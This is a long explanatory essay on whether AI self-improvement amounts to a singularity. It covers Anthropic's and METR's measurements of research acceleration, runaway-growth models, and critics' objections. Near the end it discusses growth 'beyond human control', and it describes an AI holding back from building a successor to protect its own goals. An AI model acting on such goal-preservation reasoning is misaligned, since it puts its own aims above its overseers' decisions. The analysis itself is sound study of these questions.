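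Altman could make his claim testable by using statements he has already made. *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". OpenAI has since said, according to Axios, that its Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These results will support the prediction if independent experts confirm them, though Altman never said that novel insights would amount to a singularity. His remark about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year" would provide a better test. If he said that the singularity requires research to run at ten times its old pace for several years, people could try to measure that pace, and he could turn out to be wrong.

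Cotra suggests a similar measure on Planned Obsolescence. She takes the average rate at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, over roughly the past twenty years. She asks how many years of progress at that rate would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of the scientists' intellectual work. Researchers could also estimate this figure before then. In a gradual singularity, it should climb from about one to two, then to five or ten. If it rose to 1.3 and stayed there for a decade, that would be good evidence that no takeoff had begun.

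## How much of the research must AI do by itself?

Altman counts researchers who use AI to build better AI as an early form of self-improvement. Riemer and Peter argue that AI is not improving itself as long as people start and direct the work. Both descriptions fit the same laboratories, so they disagree about what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to and how much of the work it has to do.

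### Three meanings of "self"

Taken literally, "self-improvement" describes a program that edits itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, although the language model that proposes its changes stays the same throughout. Self-editing alone is a weak criterion, because a spam filter that adjusts its settings after every message also changes itself and gets better at its job, even though it will never design anything.

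An AI might instead build its successor, as in Good's argument. The word "self" fits this case loosely, since the AI builds a better machine rather than improving itself. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement this way, as an AI system becoming able to design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". It adds that "we are not there yet". Scientific American paraphrased the condition as systems that build their successors "with little human input". A company where three people approve every training run might meet that looser condition but not Anthropic's.

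A laboratory of people and AI systems can also improve itself if its products speed up its own work. Altman's "larval" self-improvement is an example.

The three cases differ in what would happen if the staff left for a year with the computers running. The self-editing program would keep changing, and the AI that builds successors would keep building them. The laboratory would stop improving once its AI systems had finished the jobs people gave them, even if it had been improving faster than the other two.

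### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the crossover as the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than others' work on it. He adds up the effort from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. If the project contributes 60 units of useful work a year and outside researchers contribute 40, the system passes the crossover when it contributes more than 100 a year, even if all the people stay in their jobs.

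The crossover matters because a system's contribution depends on its ability, so past that point most of the effort grows whenever the system improves. If the system contributes 1 unit to a total of 101, doubling its contribution raises the total to only 102. If it contributes 900 to a total of 1,000, doubling its contribution raises the total to 1,900.

Adding up effort works well when people and machines do the same kind of work, but badly when people choose the experiments and AI runs them, because the two contributions are hard to compare. Another method is to estimate how much slower progress would be without each of them, but the resulting shares can add up to more than 100%. If progress would be half as fast without AI and would stop without people, half of it depends on AI and all of it depends on people, which makes 150%. Anyone who says that a laboratory has passed the crossover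 therefore has to explain how they divide the credit.

### Improvement without a single self

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an intelligence explosion does not require an AI system that improves itself. Separate AI services could each do one task in AI research, such as preparing data, proposing designs, writing code or testing the results. Their output would go into a common stock of tools that developers would use to build better services. No service would improve itself or have any aim beyond its own task, but the technology as a whole would improve faster as people automated more of the tasks. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement. Machine tools improve in a similar way, since people use lathes to make parts for better lathes.

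The writer Gwern Branwen had already given a reason to doubt that AI would stay divided into separate services. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that systems which choose their own actions, including what to learn from and what to compute, will outperform systems that wait for instructions. Developers would then have a strong incentive to combine the services into agents. He may well be right about the incentive, and Anthropic describes agents that already delegate hours of work to other agents. But his argument is a forecast about which design developers will adopt. Drexler's version could still count as an explosion, because Good's phrase about machines designing better machines covers both designs.

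Drexler's picture also raises the question of which work counts as building AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The loops run at very different speeds because a laboratory can adopt a new algorithm within weeks, while a new chip design has to go through manufacturing and a factory takes years to build.

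The software loop alone might cause an intelligence explosion, inside a single company. If it doesn't, Davidson and colleagues think the software and chip technology loops together still might, or all three loops together, which they call a full-stack intelligence explosion. A full-stack explosion would probably involve many companies and countries. An AI could therefore do all of the software research while people still ran every chip factory. It would meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but its progress would depend on how many chips those people delivered.

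### From tool to research agenda

According to Anthropic, its employees usually gain responsibility in stages. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Adding one stage at the bottom and another just below the top makes this a usable scale for AI.

| What people give the AI | What the AI does | What people still do |
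|---|---|---|
| A request | Answers a question or writes a few lines of code | Nearly everything, including putting the pieces together |
| A specified task | Carries it out, for example by repairing a broken button | Break the work into tasks and check each result |
| A goal | Works out a method, for example to find out why a network slows down | Choose the goals and judge whether the AI has met them |
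| An open question | Proposes explanations, designs and runs experiments, and interprets them | Choose the question and decide what would count as an answer |
| No direction | Decides which questions matter and what the next model should be | Watch over the process, or nothing at all |

A laboratory can be in several rows at once, so a full description needs the share of work in each row as well.

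The definitions of the singularity fall far apart on this scale. Klainerman requires a process that continues without ongoing human intervention, which puts his threshold in the bottom row. Riemer and Peter seem to put theirs there too. Good and Chalmers require machines that design their successors, but neither requires them to choose their own research questions, so AI that could build a better model by itself when asked would probably be enough. Altman's larval version needs only the second row, and perhaps the first.

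The definitions based on greater minds or on the pace of change set no threshold for how much of the research AI must do, because they do not depend on who does it. Aghion and colleagues' model of half-automated research and production does have a threshold, but it applies to the share of work that is automated and does not specify who sets the direction.

It isn't obvious why the bottom row should matter so much. If choosing directions takes 5% of the time in a research project and AI makes everything else instant, the project runs twenty times faster with people still choosing. The remaining 5% is a bottleneck, which limits the speedup according to Amdahl's law in computer science. Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck like this, because its engineers now produce more code than their colleagues can easily review. Leaving the choice of direction to people slows research down, but a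 twentyfold speedup would still concern most people who worry about an intelligence explosion.

The companies' own safety thresholds mix autonomy with speed. In its Preparedness Framework (2025), OpenAI rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The higher rating, "Critical", is for a model that can fully automate AI research. A model meets that threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A company could pass this speed test even if people still chose every research question.

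### What Anthropic has measured

The most widely quoted figure in *When AI builds itself* is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. We can't tell from this figure where the work belongs on the scale, because Claude's share could be 80% whether an engineer dictated every function or set a goal and left Claude to work alone.

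Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere, the article compares it with 2021 to 2025, when output had already begun to rise.) The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much this would increase a researcher's total output. He argued that if the new code is as good as the old, total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he used. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

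When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to be cautious about such answers. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial is poor evidence about AI in 2026 because those tools are long out of date, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR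 sees reasons to doubt even these estimates.

Tests on set problems avoid this difficulty. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This is superhuman work, and it belongs in the third row of the table because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was and does not apply to real training runs.

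Another experiment belongs in the fourth row. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work, which cost around $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

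Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. Its researchers deliberately picked 129 moments when a person working with Claude had made a choice that could have been better, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is real progress on a fixed set of cases, but because those cases were chosen for the person's mistakes, it doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

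In September 2026 Anthropic tried to combine such evidence into an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". It put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work can count as led by Claude while people supervise it, so the index is weak evidence about the bottom row of the table. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the commentator Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, but six months is a short trend to extend.

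OpenAI made a more modest claim the same month. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. That puts the intern in the second or third row. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

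### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment so far is a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen key employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys.

METR concluded, in a report quoted by Mowshowitz, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

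METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed most of the present acceleration to the company's use of AI in research. METR put the share at around 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

New ideas from human researchers can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models don't account for METR's result, because they first appeared in 2024, well inside METR's comparison period. But the finding does show that acceleration alone is weak evidence about who did the research, and METR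 had to rely on other data to work that out.

METR also heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, though there were signs they would soon matter more. So Anthropic's research pace may have doubled while most of the work was still in the middle rows of the table.

The doubling is much smaller than the gains staff reported in their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company as a whole would move about twice as fast. Staff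 may also use AI for extra projects they would otherwise have skipped, which raises their output without doing much to speed up the next model.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at everything else. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But further automation may already be speeding things up more than the averages show. Chalmers's point about scales also applies, because a doubling on one index might be a smaller or larger change on another.

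### Twice as fast as what?

In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict METR's doubling, which is relative to the past, while Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go now if its staff had no AI.

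Both can be true. If the earlier pace is set at 1, the present pace is 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 without the extra help. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double. The real figure is probably a little higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

Anthropic's comparison also locates Bostrom's crossover, at least if we credit AI with all the progress that would disappear without it. If research goes twice as fast with AI as it would without it, half of the progress is due to AI. On METR's central figures, the extra help from AI accounts for about 40%. If the pace has tripled and the 80% still holds, the share is 53%, and if the pace has increased only by a factor of 1.3, the share is 18%. We therefore can't tell from METR's range whether Anthropic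 has passed the crossover in this sense.

Anthropic's system cards gave lower figures. Mowshowitz reports that September's card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. The Haiku figure measures the same thing as METR's 1.9. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on the same choice of comparison. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In the 2025 version of the policy, that phrase meant two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, within one year. METR found roughly two years of progress in one, but it counted from 2024 and used a different measure.

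### Who supplies the evidence

Almost all of these measurements come from the companies whose progress they describe. Claude wrote the code and judged whether many of the coding sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic decided which results to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Such a company gains from appearing to make fast progress. But it also has reasons to look safe, and a finding that AI research is speeding up can bring stricter precautions, so it is hard to say whether to expect the results to overstate or understate the progress.

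METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. By August, Anthropic's models were scoring close to the maximum on its best tests, which left little room to measure further improvement. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

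METR's own report only partly solves the problem. METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic and other companies give it free access to their models. It reached its own conclusions, with some disagreement among its staff. The full report ran to about a hundred pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, but it means that outsiders may see less of the evidence for self-improvement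 when that evidence is stronger.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement either. Mowshowitz observes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that the scores of released models alone would also fit a steady trend with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Estimates from outside the companies are rough. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI*, from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, but research engineering is only part of the research.

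The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to sort the improvements into those that came from people and those that came from AI agents. Anyone can check the sorting against the contest's public record. But results from a model that trains in minutes may not apply to one that takes months and tens of thousands of chips to train.

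## When does self-improvement run away?

AI can speed up AI research for years without causing an intelligence explosion. Each gain in speed may help produce the next one, or harder problems may cancel it out. Several researchers have tried to define a measurable condition that distinguishes these two cases.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expresses how fast a system's intelligence rises as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

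Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and doubling its intelligence doubles its optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles along with intelligence, the system gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is runaway only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

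That condition assumes that optimization power only keeps pace with intelligence. Under this assumption, it seems hard to meet, because people usually find the easy improvements first. But if a system with twice the intelligence does four times as much useful research, growth can run away even if recalcitrance rises by half with each doubling of intelligence. The formula doesn't show which case is realistic, and there are no agreed units for intelligence or recalcitrance.

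### Doublings of software and doublings of effort

Later writers often avoid the problem of units by measuring software instead of intelligence. Software capability has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth use a parameter called r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The basic model assumes that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed.

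Suppose r is 1 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far. They need another 100 units to double the software's efficiency, then 200 for the next doubling and 400 for the one after. But each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The work required and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work, so it takes longer even with twice the workforce. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

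| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time until software is 32 times better | 17 months | 30 months | 15.5 years |

Growth is runaway when r is greater than 1. With r = 2, the doubling times add up to about twenty and a half months, which would mean infinite growth in a finite time. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then. The twentieth doubling would have to take about six hours, and no laboratory could train and test a large model that quickly.

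With r = 0.5, self-improvement happens but slows down, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Suppose a company's software has been doubling once a year, and a sudden supply of AI researchers cuts the next doubling to two months. The following doublings take four, eight and sixteen months. After fourteen months the software is eight times better, which would have taken three years at the old pace. But the fourth doubling takes longer than the old ones did, and the company needs outside help, such as more chips, to return to its former speed.

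A fast start therefore doesn't show that growth will run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the number is above 1. The number also doesn't have to cross 1 at any particular level of ability, so AI could reach human level without setting off runaway growth.

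In the r model, an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to become more intelligent. Better software just makes it possible to run more copies of an equally able researcher. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### The time between generations

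The model also assumes that every small improvement immediately contributes to the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the process to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step may last months.

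Suppose a laboratory produces a new model every six months. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second is four times as capable as the first, and the third is sixteen times as capable as the second. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, so growth is runaway. But capability remains finite at any given date, because only a finite number of models have appeared by then and each is only finitely better than the last.

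A blow-up would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Capability would then pass every limit even if each generation added the same small amount, or a slowly shrinking one. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

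He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, progress would be exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb. This is the only phase in which growth would be runaway. Once generation times stopped falling, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, capability would level off.

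Self-improvement could plateau well below the highest possible intelligence. Ord lists limits on silicon chips, on what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and on training data, which lack much of what people know but never write down. Flaws in the first AI in the series might stop the process even earlier.

People living through a period of self-improvement might struggle to tell which kind of growth they were seeing. Ord shows that capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in this pattern forever without a blow-up, though many would expect one. Small measurement errors could also hide the difference. With a first doubling of six months, software becomes 32 times better in about 27 months if r is 1.1, where growth runs away, and in about 35 months if r is 0.9, where it fizzles. Rough data from the first two or three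 years could easily fit both.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both have tripled every year, r is about 1. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give a substantial probability that r is above 1. The summary calls this evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form.

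Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a simulation to account for this uncertainty. They assumed a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. They also assumed that automation would initially speed up progress 2 to 32 times, and that software could become at least a million times more efficient before it reached its limits. In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in about 20%, it made at least ten.

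The 60% chance of acceleration was an input to the simulation, so the results can't be evidence for it. The other 60% figure is about fitting three years of progress into one, which a large enough initial speed-up could do even if progress then slowed down.

These calculations begin with full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's feedback loops are strong enough to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in so many ways, as two of them explained in a July note for METR (2026).

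Their main estimate of the return to research, which corresponds to r, is 1. At that value, the loop can keep accelerating only if doubling software efficiency at least doubles the effective research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain is only about 9% per point, and a 15% return would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that current loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

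The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, but they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If inputs still triple, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. Another estimate, for small models, is that efficiency grows by only 50% a year, which would put the threshold above 40%.

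Their 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return would be about 19% a point, which is above their threshold. They call the calculation very rough, and the METR note says its authors cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The evidence doesn't seem to show runaway growth, but it also seems much too weak to show that runaway growth is far off.

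Forecasters in 2025 doubted that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would soon speed up sharply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study of forecasts from that August. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before seeing the AI systems of 2026.

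### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This claim requires more than runaway growth, since a loop that ran away for a year and stopped slightly above the human level would not confirm it. Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis have given too little evidence that growth could be so fast for so long.

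He objects that good ideas become harder to find. His best example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If every field gets harder in this way, machines that design better machines may only offset the growing difficulty, without speeding up progress.

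But the same example can support the other side. Density doubled about twenty times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, so the research needed for each doubling rose by only about 15% from one to the next, while in the r model the workforce doubles each time. If improvements in AI software got harder at the same rate as improvements in chips, r would be about 5 and growth would run away easily. Growth runs away if the supply of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, but Thorstad's example shows only that the difficulty rises. He could fairly reply that AI software may be a much harder case than chips, and the estimates of r allow for that.

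Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Like Chalmers's argument, this depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously right for measuring intelligence. For an intelligence explosion, a more useful measure is probably how much extra AI research a better system does.

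In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) thought the record up to 2025 was enough to reject the idea of runaway self-improvement. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then stalled. He added that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. MMLU is a poor choice for this argument because scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. His point about experiments is better, though it concerns systems that are now out of date.

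Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because any step that AI can't improve limits the gain from all the others, as in Amdahl's law. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure a thousand times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", since progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

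Computing power for experiments might be the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. AI might reduce the computing power needed by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. An attempt to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips was inconclusive.

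The best reply is that bottlenecks can change, since AI researchers would have a strong incentive to work on the slowest part of the process. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so the computing power that the r model holds fixed would grow. But these economic feedback loops are slower, and AI might still never get past a step that needs, say, years of observation.

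The objection from physical limits is certainly right that growth can't continue forever, because transistors can't become smaller than atoms and computers need energy and money. But the singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, doesn't require endless growth. Davidson and Houlden assume, at the low end of their range, that software could become a million times more efficient on existing chips. That would allow about twenty doublings before hardware had to improve. Their range is a guess, though, and a million times more efficiency might bring far less than a million times more intelligence. The known physical limits are probably too distant to rule out the hypothesis, so Thorstad's case against it relies more on diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

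*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* offers a different reason for a loop to stop. People currently have no reliable way to make sure that an AI more capable than they are will share their goals. An AI considering building a more capable successor would face the same problem, so it might have reason to hold back. In Chalmers's terms, this is a motivational defeater, and it could stop the process even if r were 2. The AI would not have this reason to hold back if it had no goals it cared about protecting, or if it had a dependable way to pass them on.

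### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about these questions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They had invited 182. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

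Twenty of the twenty-five researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive, so at least eleven did both. These views don't necessarily conflict, because someone can worry about an event they think is unlikely, or about a speed-up that never becomes an explosion. Eighteen raised the worry that automated research would make other risks from AI worse.

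Researchers mentioned computing power in eleven interviews, more than any other constraint, and raised worries about data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce many ideas.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections proved wrong. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

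Both groups have reasons for their views. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but some interviewees noted that believers tend to choose company jobs and that companies have to impress investors. Academics don't have those incentives, but their colleagues reward criticism and remember decades of failed promises about AI.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, although Field and colleagues also write that all but one accepted the possibility. We can't infer from either count how common such views are in the field, because the sample was small and not random, and the researchers found many participants through papers and workshops on closely related topics. They also used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

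The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building ever better AI, faster each time, leading to exponential growth and eventually no need for human intervention. Exponential growth corresponds to r = 1, where each doubling takes as long as the last. Cunningham and colleagues use the same phrase only for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. A participant could therefore expect an intelligence explosion by the interviewers' definition without expecting runaway growth or an explosion by the economists' definition.

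### If the loop levels off

Suppose AI makes AI research five times as fast for three years, and then progress falls back to its old pace. The world has had fifteen years of progress in three. People who associate the singularity with growth that never stops will say this wasn't a singularity.

But levelling off alone can't disqualify it as a singularity, because then nothing could ever qualify. Physical limits end even the r = 2 sequence, and Ord's explosion also ends in a plateau.

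Whether growth was ever runaway shouldn't decide the matter either. With r = 2 and a ceiling after three doublings, growth runs away for about thirteen months and leaves software only eight times more efficient. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the curve kept its old shape. If growth had been exponential before, it would stay exponential and never run away, but the speed-up would probably change the world far more than the brief runaway.

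On the self-improvement view, the most sensible test is how capable the machines have become by the time the loop levels off. Chalmers wouldn't call it a singularity if AI ended up only slightly better than the best human researchers, though the speed-up would still be valuable. His definition is met if machines that design better machines rapidly reach what he calls AI++, even if nothing improves afterwards.

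While the loop is still running, this test can't show whether self-improvement will run away or slow down. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with either outcome. In the example where r was 0.5, the company's software also improved much faster than before, until its fourth doubling took sixteen months.

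## Is loss of control part of the definition?

The word "runaway" can describe growth that feeds on itself or growth that nobody can control. Growth can be runaway in the first sense even if someone could stop it at any moment. Many people now define the singularity in the second sense.

### From "runaway" to "uncontrollable"

The opening of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* has changed to include loss of control. An old copy, from late 2017 or after, begins with a superintelligence that sets off "runaway technological growth", and its introduction does not mention control. By March 2026, the article began with growth that "accelerates beyond human control". That was four months before Altman's podcast, so the phrase did not come from the dispute that followed the podcast.

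Reference works and journalists use similar wording. IBM's introduction, *What is the technological singularity?* (Mucci, 2024), calls the growth "uncontrollable and irreversible". EBSCO's *Technological singularity* says technology may one day "surpass human control and understanding". Rigsby's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Has Reached the Singularity* explains the term as the point where AI advances faster than people can "easily predict or control". Axios describes an intelligence explosion that transforms civilisation "faster than humanity can understand or control".

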